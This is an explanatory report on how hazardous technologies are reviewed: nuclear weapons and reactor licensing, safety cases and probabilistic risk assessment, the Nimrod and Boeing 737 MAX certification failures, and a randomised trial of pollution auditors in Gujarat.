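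Numerical standards let reviewers compare two designs and require the developer to state assumptions that a reviewer can challenge. They work best for equipment whose failures engineers can test and model. For deliberate misuse, or a technology with little history, a precise figure would mostly reflect guesses, so a qualitative standard better reflects what is known. It still has to be specific enough to check. The two-person rule meets that test, but a phrase like "non-trivial likelihood" is so vague that the reviewer has to set the standard.

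### Early and late review

Early in development, reviewers have little evidence to work with, but their findings can still change the design. By the time they have a finished system to examine, the developer has spent most of the money.

The Department of Defense reviews a weapon several times before it enters service. An initial safety study examines the design and the plans for using it before full-scale engineering begins. The armed service concerned may add a preliminary study and an interim one, usually after technical design reviews, while corrections are still fairly cheap. In the pre-operational study, the last before the weapon enters service, reviewers decide whether the system meets the four standards. They look at analyses of how someone might launch the weapon by mistake or without authority, identify any design criteria that the weapon fails or that officials have waived, and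 draft the safety rules. The service may not take custody of the weapon until those rules are in force. Another review follows within about two years, because crews may handle the weapon differently than its designers expected.

The full safety analysis for Mars 2020, for example, came late. A first nuclear risk assessment appeared in January 2014, and NASA decided to go ahead a year later. By the time the final safety analysis report arrived in July 2019, a year before launch, NASA had designed the rover, chosen the rocket and invested in the plutonium generator. *Nuclear Risk Assessment 2019 Update for the Mars 2020 Mission* (Clayton, Wilkes and colleagues, 2019) revised the risk assessment that September. The United Nations space office, UNOOSA (2024), records that the mission largely followed the older review process, though the final launch decision followed the new memorandum. An unwelcome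 finding in 2019 would have meant delaying the mission, and launch windows to Mars open only about every 26 months.

Under the 2019 memorandum, the safety board is to start work soon after the conceptual design and warn the agency about gaps before the safety report is complete. Sandia National Laboratories' *Space Nuclear Systems Launch Safety* describes three levels of analysis that mission planners can use to fit this schedule. A scoping study tests a few configurations in typical launch accidents, a preliminary evaluation uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions to estimate the likely tier, and the full analysis covers a much wider range of accidents.

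Reactor licensing requires a legal decision at each stage. Under the NRC's older process, a company first applies for a construction permit with a preliminary safety analysis, which can leave parts of the design open. It then builds the plant and submits a final analysis to get an operating licence. Construction can start sooner this way, but the hardest decision comes after the company has paid for the plant. The owner of the Shoreham plant on Long Island spent about $6 billion on it and then fought local and state governments for years over an evacuation plan. The plant had never run commercially when the owner agreed in 1989 to close it.

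That year the NRC introduced another route, in which it makes more of the decisions earlier. It can approve a site and a standard design separately, before any company commits to building there. A combined licence then covers both construction and operation. The licence lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass, and the company may not load fuel until the NRC finds that the plant has passed them. The NRC therefore decides early whether the design is safe enough, and later checks mainly whether the company built what the NRC approved. The NRC's 2026 reforms may change many of these details.

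Staged approval works only if the regulator can still refuse at the last stage. After several favourable decisions and years of spending, a refusal becomes expensive for everyone involved. The combined licence reduces the pressure to approve because the regulator and the applicant agree on the final tests before construction, when neither knows whether the plant will pass.

### What reopens an approval

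An approval covers a particular system used in a particular way. For nuclear weapons, a new certification is required after any "significant" change to equipment, software, procedures or facilities, meaning one that could degrade safety or control. The U.S. Air Force is more specific about ordinary equipment used around the weapons, requiring new approval for changes that could affect the equipment's main structure, power systems, steering, brakes or software.

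A military commander who plans to operate a weapon in a new way must tell the chair of the safety group, who decides whether the weapon needs new rules and a new study. An accident, an unsafe condition found in service or a proposed change to the safety rules can also lead to a special study. The armed service can order one, and a senior Pentagon official outside the service can request one, so the decision does not rest only with the organisation that would have to stop using the weapon.

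Reactor operators have more freedom. Under a long-standing NRC rule, a company may alter a licensed plant without prior approval unless the change meets one of several tests, such as more than minimally raising the frequency of an accident already analysed or making a new type of accident possible. The company screens changes itself and keeps records that NRC inspectors can check. The NRC also faces limits on reopening its own decisions. To order an improvement that is not needed for adequate protection, it generally has to show a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost. This gives investors some certainty, but an existing plant can stay below the standard a new one would have to meet.

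Pathogen research has the fastest trigger for review because an experiment can produce something nobody planned. If a funded project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the lead researcher must stop work immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. This rule depends on someone noticing the change, usually the researcher whose work would stop.

In all these regimes the developer makes many of the first judgements about whether a change matters. Changes that each look minor can together produce a system that no reviewer has examined. Reviews at fixed intervals, such as the five-yearly reviews of nuclear weapons, help because they start from the system as it now is. They also catch cases where knowledge of the system has changed but the system has not, as happened with the three-dimensional warhead simulations. For space power sources, the 2019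 memorandum recommends that agencies review their general safety analyses every year.

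## The safety case the developer submits

When a rule requires a review, the developer submits a safety case to show that its system meets the standard. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to three British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Requiring operators to argue explicitly that a plant was safe was meant to help prevent similar catastrophes.

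The developer usually writes the safety case because it knows the system best. It also wants approval, which can lead it to mislead the reviewers and itself without anyone lying.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. The evidence might be test results, maintenance records or calculations, and the argument explains why that evidence is enough to support the claim. The definition in ONR's *Introduction to Safety Case Presentation* requires a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence. (ONR, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, is Britain's nuclear regulator.)

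Suppose an aircraft maker claims that leaking fuel will not destroy its aircraft. Nobody can test a claim that broad directly, so the maker divides it into smaller ones.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What the argument assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel rarely leaks near the hot pipes | Records of past leaks | Crews will use and maintain the aircraft as they did before |
| Insulation keeps any leaked fuel off the pipes | Inspection of a new aircraft | The insulation stays intact as the aircraft ages |
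| The crew can put out a fire that starts anyway | Tests of the extinguishers | The extinguishers reach every place where fuel can collect |

Even if all the evidence here is accurate, the aircraft could still catch fire, because one of the assumptions might be false. A reviewer who checks only the evidence would miss the false assumption.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* ranks the kinds of argument used in a safety case from generally strongest to weakest. Formal proofs and repeatable measurements come first, then statistical estimates, then independent review. Indirect arguments, such as the claim that competent staff followed a good process, come last. A reviewer short of time can start by checking which kind of argument supports the most important claims.

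### Calculating the chance of an accident

Many safety cases rely on a probabilistic risk assessment. Suppose a cooling pipe in a nuclear plant breaks about once in 100 years. A safety system should then supply water, but it fails 1 time in 1,000. If it fails, the containment building should hold in the radioactive material, but it fails 1 time in 10. The chance of a release through this sequence of failures is:

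1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000 a year

Analysts set out such sequences in an event tree, a diagram that starts with an initial failure and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. A full assessment adds up the results of thousands of sequences. To estimate how often a safeguard fails, analysts use a fault tree, which starts from the failure and works back to the stuck valves, broken pumps and human errors that could cause it. This lets them use records of how often its parts fail to estimate the reliability of a system that has never failed.

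The developer has to estimate each safeguard's chance of failing after everything earlier in the sequence has gone wrong. In the example, the safety system might fail 1 time in 1,000 in routine tests. But if one pipe break in 50 also floods the system's pumps, the chance of a release rises roughly twentyfold, to about 1 in 48,000 a year. The test results would still be correct, but only for routine conditions.

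### Failures with a shared cause

Backups are the usual way to make a safeguard more reliable. If each of two pumps fails 1 time in 100, and they fail independently, both will fail together about 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that stops both pumps, such as a bad batch of parts or a mistake in the maintenance manual. The chance that both fail is then:

(0.9 × 0.01)² + (0.1 × 0.01) = 0.00108, or about 1 in 900

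Shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of that total. Adding a third identical pump would hardly help if the same causes would stop it too. The chance of losing all three would still be about 1 in 1,000, while a calculation that assumed the pumps fail independently would give 1 in a million.

A tenth is a high share for equipment that engineers have studied for decades. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, put the share at about 1% for motor-driven pumps that fail to start in American nuclear plants. At 1%, both pumps would fail about 1 time in 5,000, still twice as often as if they failed independently. The share rises to about 3.5% among failures with an environmental cause, such as heat or debris.

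American plants recorded about 33 common-cause events a year in 1997–2001 but about three in 2017–2020. The decline is good for safety, but it leaves analysts with less data, and Ma and colleagues expect the estimates to become harder to make.

Using different kinds of equipment reduces shared weaknesses but does not remove them all. At the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 1998, the packing failed both on pumps driven by electric motors and on a pump driven by a steam turbine. The NRC's current handbook advises its analysts to treat this kind of failure as an uncertainty in the result instead of modeling it explicitly, because there is too little data. The calculated risk can therefore leave out failures like the one at Sequoyah.

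### The Reactor Safety Study

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) pioneered the use of these methods on nuclear power. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people over three years. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and said the true probability could be about five times higher or lower.

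The summary made this sound very reassuring. With 100 reactors in operation, it put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million a year, about the same as for a meteor striking an American population centre. It acknowledged that nobody could prove the study had covered every possible accident, but said the team was unlikely to have missed one that would significantly change the total.

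Congressman Morris Udall had misgivings about the study, and the NRC appointed an outside group under the physicist Harold Lewis to examine it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, supported the method but found the study's uncertainty "greatly understated". The data were often inadequate, some of the statistics were wrong, and the study team could not properly quantify common-cause failures.

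The reviewers could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. It relied on cautious regulatory assumptions and gave operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, both of which made the risk look larger. But it also neglected common causes of failure and left out some accidents, which made the risk look smaller. One member, Frank von Hippel of Princeton, doubted that the method could give high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience.

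The group also found the study so hard to follow that outsiders could barely check it. In January 1979 the NRC (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not consider the overall risk figure reliable. It told its staff they could still use the study's estimates to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a decision.

Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Reactor Safety Study had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important contributors to the risk, and the accident involved both. According to an NRC history, this match restored the method's reputation. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect those findings. The study's ranking of dangers was therefore useful even though its estimate of total risk was unreliable,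 and the NRC had given the ranking too little attention.

*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, defends the total. It argues that the study's figures probably overstated the risk and that, if they understated it, they did so by a factor of less than four.

### Calculated and observed accidents

The accident record offers a rough check on such calculations. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) compared the calculations with the record for the NRC in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*. They counted core damage, which is less severe than a melted core.

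| Basis of the estimate | Accidents per 100,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study (core melt) | 5, with a stated range of 1 to 25 |
| More recent calculations for 61 US reactors | 5 on average; from 0.4 to 10 at individual reactors |
| US accident record | About 30, with a range of 1 to 80 |
| World accident record | 10 to 200, depending on which accidents and reactors researchers count |

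The accident record of American reactors suggests a risk about six times the calculated average, but that estimate is based on one accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. The estimate's uncertainty range includes the calculated figure, so the record cannot show that the calculations are wrong.

The worldwide accident record is harder to reconcile with them. One count of six accidents in 15,400 reactor-years gives a range of 20 to 70 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, and even the bottom of that range is four times the American average. Siu and colleagues reply that a world average combines very different designs, sites and regulators, and ignores the improvements plants made after each accident.

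This is a good reason not to apply the world average to a particular American plant. It is a weaker defence of the calculations in general, because operators can fix the cause of any accident and then argue that it no longer counts. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap should prompt analysts to re-examine their models. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) go further in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* and recommend combining the calculations with accident statistics, particularly when estimating overall risk.

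A risk analysis is more likely to be wrong because it omits a type of accident than because it misjudges the failure rates of pumps and valves, which agree fairly well with experience. Analysts developed detailed fire models only after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 1975. They began to study accidents at shut-down reactors after French work published in 1990 showed that the risk could be comparable to that at full power. Published uncertainty ranges usually cover only the input figures, not errors in the model or hazards the analysis omitted, which may include sabotage and ageing.

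The result also depends on who does the calculation. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group often critical of the nuclear industry, compared the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas with Callaway in Missouri, which shared its standard design. Some events were supposedly 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway. The group also reports in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* that when industry analysts reassessed the ten most serious events in an early NRC survey, their risk figures averaged only 11.8% of the NRC's. These comparisons cannot show whose figures were right, but they give a reviewer good reason to examine the assumptions behind a favourable number.

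### The chance that the argument is wrong

Some calculated risks are too small for any accident record to check. For new reactor designs, Siu and colleagues report estimates of core damage as low as 4 in 100 million a year. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a figure is only the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

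P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A risk assessment estimates P(X|A), the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, but the person deciding whether to allow the technology needs to know P(X), the overall probability of the disaster.

Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues also assume that if the argument is flawed, the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The total is then:

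(1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

This is a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the report had found the disaster impossible, the answer would hardly change.

The weak point is the risk assumed for cases where the argument is flawed. If that risk were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be only about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that the risk given a flawed argument is usually very hard to estimate. Their reasoning therefore shows that a calculation cannot by itself justify believing in a one-in-a-billion risk, but not that the true risk is one in a million.

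There is better evidence on how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny that papers in top journals do. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the times they give a drug, even though the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it. Together these figures make a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw look plausible and perhaps optimistic, although neither measures errors in risk assessments.

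An argument can go wrong in its calculations, its model or its underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test left a lithium-7 reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with a yield of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin greatly underestimated the age of the Earth because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. Rechecking the calculations would have caught NASA's error but not Kelvin's.

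Uncertainty could in principle lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but when the estimate is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. The correction matters little for larger risks. With the same assumptions, a reactor's calculated risk of 1 in 20,000 a year would rise by only about 2%. The correction matters much more for the Pentagon's limit of one in a billion for accidental detonation in normal conditions. If the argument that a warhead meets this limit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of detonation given a flaw would have to be below one in a million to keep the overall risk within the limit.

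A second safety argument helps if it does not depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. As with the backup pumps, a shared weakness would undo most of that gain. Reviewers with the same training as the developer may make the same mistakes.

### The collider reviews

Ord and colleagues tested their reasoning on particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the Earth into the same matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space and that stars survive them. They calculated a risk below 2 in a billion for each year of operation.

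The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the safety argument relied too heavily on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. Even if such disasters were common in the universe, anyone able to consider the question would be living on a planet that had escaped them so far.

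Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original limit. The episode is strong evidence that experts can miss a gap in an important safety argument, but it is no evidence that such gaps usually hide a large risk.

For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the main worry was that it might create black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it with three arguments:

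- Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate almost at once.
- If they did not, those that cosmic rays create should keep their electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped many of them without harm.
- If they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Each argument covers the possibility that an earlier one fails. Ord and colleagues thought this made the case much stronger, but they did not think it settled the question. They supposed that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. To stay within that limit, with 6.5 billion people at risk and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to assume it was that low.

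Mangano was far more confident. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a talk in which he spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. That figure assumes the physics is right, so lowering it further would barely change the overall risk, which comes almost entirely from the possibility that the physics is wrong.

Critics of the formula worry that it could be used to forbid any action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, refusing to drop the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper, concluding that someone who thought the paper 90% likely to be wrong should still raise a one-in-a-billion risk estimate to about 1 in 10 million.

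### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach. A safety case for the Nimrod fleet, completed the year before, had concluded that the aircraft was safe.

The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) explains that BAE Systems had drawn up the safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team, while the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", but had given the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the work properly. These hazards included the fire hazard involving the hot pipe.

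*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes the preparation of the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft. The work took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, but none of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and few of them knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

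The assumptions in the earlier aircraft example were all doubtful for the Nimrod. The RAF had been flying it more heavily since the late 1990s, maintenance problems had grown as it aged, and the bay where the fire started had no fire suppression system. Fuel had also leaked in the 1970s and 1980s, but people had come to treat the leaks as normal because none of them had destroyed an aircraft.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft produced long documents that gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. The consultants set out to show that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for ways it might not be. Auditors then paid more attention to whether the consultants had followed the process than to whether the argument was any good.

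Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard about much the same problems with railway safety cases. One witness, a former railway inspector, said that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

### What defenders of safety cases reply

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep them. He blamed the way people had used them. A good safety case makes its authors state what they are relying on, so that other people can challenge it. The Nimrod team had listed the fatal hazard, and reviewers reading the document critically could have seen that nobody had resolved it.

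Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the danger, with front-line crews having a major role in writing them. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York, similarly suggested that developers argue that they have controlled the risks, and point out where they have not, instead of arguing that the system is safe.

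Kelly also warned that a large, colourful tree diagram of claims can make both its authors and its readers too confident, though the number of boxes doesn't measure the quality of the argument.

The UK Ministry of Defence still uses safety cases. Its *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) gives Ministry projects guidance on preparing one, and the UK Government's manual for military aircraft includes a worked example.

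The defenders are right that a bad safety case does not discredit the idea. But the same faults appeared on the railways and in military aviation, which suggests that careless authors were only part of the problem. An organisation that needs approval will usually find it easier to write a reassuring document than to look hard for reasons to ground its own aircraft.

Haddon-Cave proposed moving safety case work from industry to the regulator and the armed services. This would involve people who know how the aircraft behaves in use and who may have to fly in it, but the services would also be judging the safety of aircraft they wanted to keep flying. Kelly noted that a safety case needs one person skilled at building the argument and another skilled at attacking it, and that the second is too often missing.

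## Choosing reviewers and keeping them independent

The independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case was a separate company from the one that wrote it, but the case was still accepted unfinished. Reviewers can be independent in some respects and not others, so it helps to consider separately who appoints them, who pays them, who controls their access to evidence, where they are likely to work next, and whether they know enough to do the review.

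A developer that appoints its own reviewers can pick lenient ones and drop strict ones. If it also pays them, they have a reason to please it. Reviewers with secure salaries may still go easy on a company they might later work for. Independent reviewers who do not understand the technology can do little more than check the paperwork.

The United States has used four quite different arrangements for reactors, weapons plants and aircraft.

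| Reviewer | Who appoints | Who pays | Access to evidence | Likely next job | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | The NRC's commissioners | The NRC, by the day | Material from the applicant and NRC staff | Varied; membership is part-time | Senior specialists in several fields |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | The president, with Senate approval | Congress | Power to investigate; the department must cooperate | Varied | Its own technical staff |
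| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | The industry | The industry | Very good, but the findings are confidential | Often back to a nuclear utility | Current experience of running plants |
| Boeing's representatives for the aviation regulator | Boeing, under the regulator's supervision | Boeing | Very good, but they need not pass everything on | Boeing | Detailed knowledge of the aircraft |

### A committee for reactors and a board for weapons plants

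The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advises the NRC on the hazards of reactors and on proposed safety standards. Under *42 USC 2039*, the NRC's commissioners appoint up to 15 members for four-year terms, and the members choose their own chairman. NRC staff carry out the main safety review. The committee is independent of the staff and reports directly to the commissioners, so it checks the regulator's work as well as the applicant's.

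In 1956 the committee wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, that there was not enough evidence that a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe at its site. The Commission kept the letter from the public and issued a construction permit. The following year Congress wrote the committee into law and required it to report publicly on power reactor applications. Most of its meetings are now open. In 1992 it published 50 letters, according to a list kept by the NRC, including three on large-scale tests for a new Westinghouse reactor design and one on converting to the metric system.

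Such a wide remit takes time away from the hardest cases. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC planned to strengthen the committee by no longer requiring it to review every case (*Task V.C*). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023), which campaigns for advanced reactors, also wanted to change how the committee works, in line with Congress's wish for more efficient licensing. A presidential order of May 2025 went further, cutting the committee's functions to the legal minimum and directing it to focus on issues that are "unique, novel and noteworthy" (NRC, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*). This could make good use of scarce experts, but somebody has to decide which issues are novel before the committee sees them.

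The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees the Department of Energy's weapons plants, which the NRC does not license. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. The board can only make recommendations, but the department and its contractors must cooperate fully with it. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat to the public, it must report directly to the president.

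An early case shows how much a board can do without legal power to close a plant. The HB-Line, a facility that processed plutonium-238 at the Savannah River site in South Carolina, had been shut since 1987. It restarted in July 1991, after both the contractor and the department had reviewed its readiness. Seven days later plutonium contaminated workers, and operations stopped for about three months. They had stopped twice more by March 1992, when a worker at the site gave the board's staff the name of a colleague who doubted the safety checks on the line.

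The board investigated and told the department in May to delay the next restart and redo the readiness reviews. The department agreed, and the line was still shut at the end of the year. According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Annual Report to Congress* (1993), the board had by then made 84 recommendations, and the Secretary of Energy had accepted all of them. The audits of the nuclear forces showed that accepted advice is not always acted on, but in this case the department did act.

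The arrangement also has weaknesses. The president who nominates the board's members also appoints the energy secretary they advise. Seats can stay empty, as when a member died in September 1991 and eleven months passed before the Senate confirmed a successor. In 2018 the department issued an order limiting the information and facilities open to the board, and Congress had to change the law to guarantee the board "prompt and unfettered access".

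### Peer review by the nuclear industry

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) belongs to the companies it reviews. American nuclear utilities set it up in 1979, a few months after Three Mile Island, because another serious accident at any plant could have ruined every utility. About every two years, a team that includes staff on loan from other utilities visits each plant, watches crews at work and questions managers. INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

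The industry appoints the reviewers, pays them and will probably employ them afterwards. But no plant chooses its own reviewers, and the other companies have a strong interest in finding its weaknesses. The borrowed staff also know the work well because they do it themselves. INPO keeps the grades confidential so that plants will be candid. However, chief executives learn how their peers scored, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

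INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board of directors that senior management was at fault, and the company's top two executives soon left. INPO had much more influence once a regulator had closed the plant, so Peach Bottom is poor evidence that peer review could replace a regulator. INPO's confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking how often its teams miss something serious.

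### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has delegated some of the work of certifying American aircraft to manufacturers for more than fifty years. Regulators in other countries do the same, because a manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft best. American airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, so delegation was compatible with a very good safety record.

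The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down then. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

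In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the Boeing 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approving the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. This shift included MCAS, a flight-control system. The FAA at first reserved the right to review the MCAS software itself, but late in the process it left the final approval to Boeing, according to Insurance Journal's (2020) report on an official timeline of the certification.

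The FAA did not know some important facts about MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, gives several examples:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds.
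- In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They feared that calling it new would lead to more certification work and pilot training.
- In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the nose at low speed. Hours later it asked the FAA to approve removing MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

Boeing also failed to submit certification documents on the stronger version, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

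About 1,500 Boeing employees were authorised to act on the FAA's behalf. Four of them knew about the simulator test, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2015 one of these representatives asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 one raised concerns about repeated activation. Both problems contributed to the crashes. Boeing did not resolve the concerns, and they did not reach the FAA. In several cases no rule required the representatives to report them.

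The representatives also had reasons to keep quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's internal procedures limited direct contact with the FAA, so even asking it a question was difficult.

Two official inquiries suggest that following the existing rules more carefully would not have been enough. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An international review commissioned by the FAA found that the agency could not independently judge whether Boeing was doing its delegated work on MCAS adequately. The House committee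 thinks FAA specialists would probably have spotted the danger if they had known the details. That is plausible, since Boeing's own representatives had spotted much of it, but the claim is easier to make in hindsight.

Taking work back from Boeing would not have made the FAA independent of the company. FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, including over lightning protection on the 787. After the crashes, while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, it ran simulator tests of how pilots react to an MCAS failure. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing inappropriately influenced these tests.

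In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it at manufacturers of large airliners, and companies face penalties for interfering with them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond.

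The act deals mainly with access to evidence and partly with appointment. Boeing still pays the representatives. In 2024, an expert panel set up under the act reported that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation against them, but that managers could still retaliate through pay decisions.

### The Gujarat auditor trial

We cannot tell from the 737 MAX inquiries how much difference independent reviewers would have made, because nobody can repeat the certification with different reviewers. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) made that kind of comparison for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

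Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had needed an annual audit, and most hired a private firm to do it. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But factories could still shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

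The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
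- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The researchers also had the colleges re-check some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulates from boilers, only 7% of the auditors' readings were above the legal limit, compared with 59% in the re-checks. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspiciously clean. Across all the pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory complying with the law.

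The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more pollution at the factories under the new one, so better incentives changed their reporting, and the result did not depend on attracting more honest firms.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

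The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made almost all the reductions. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where factories expected the regulator to act on them.

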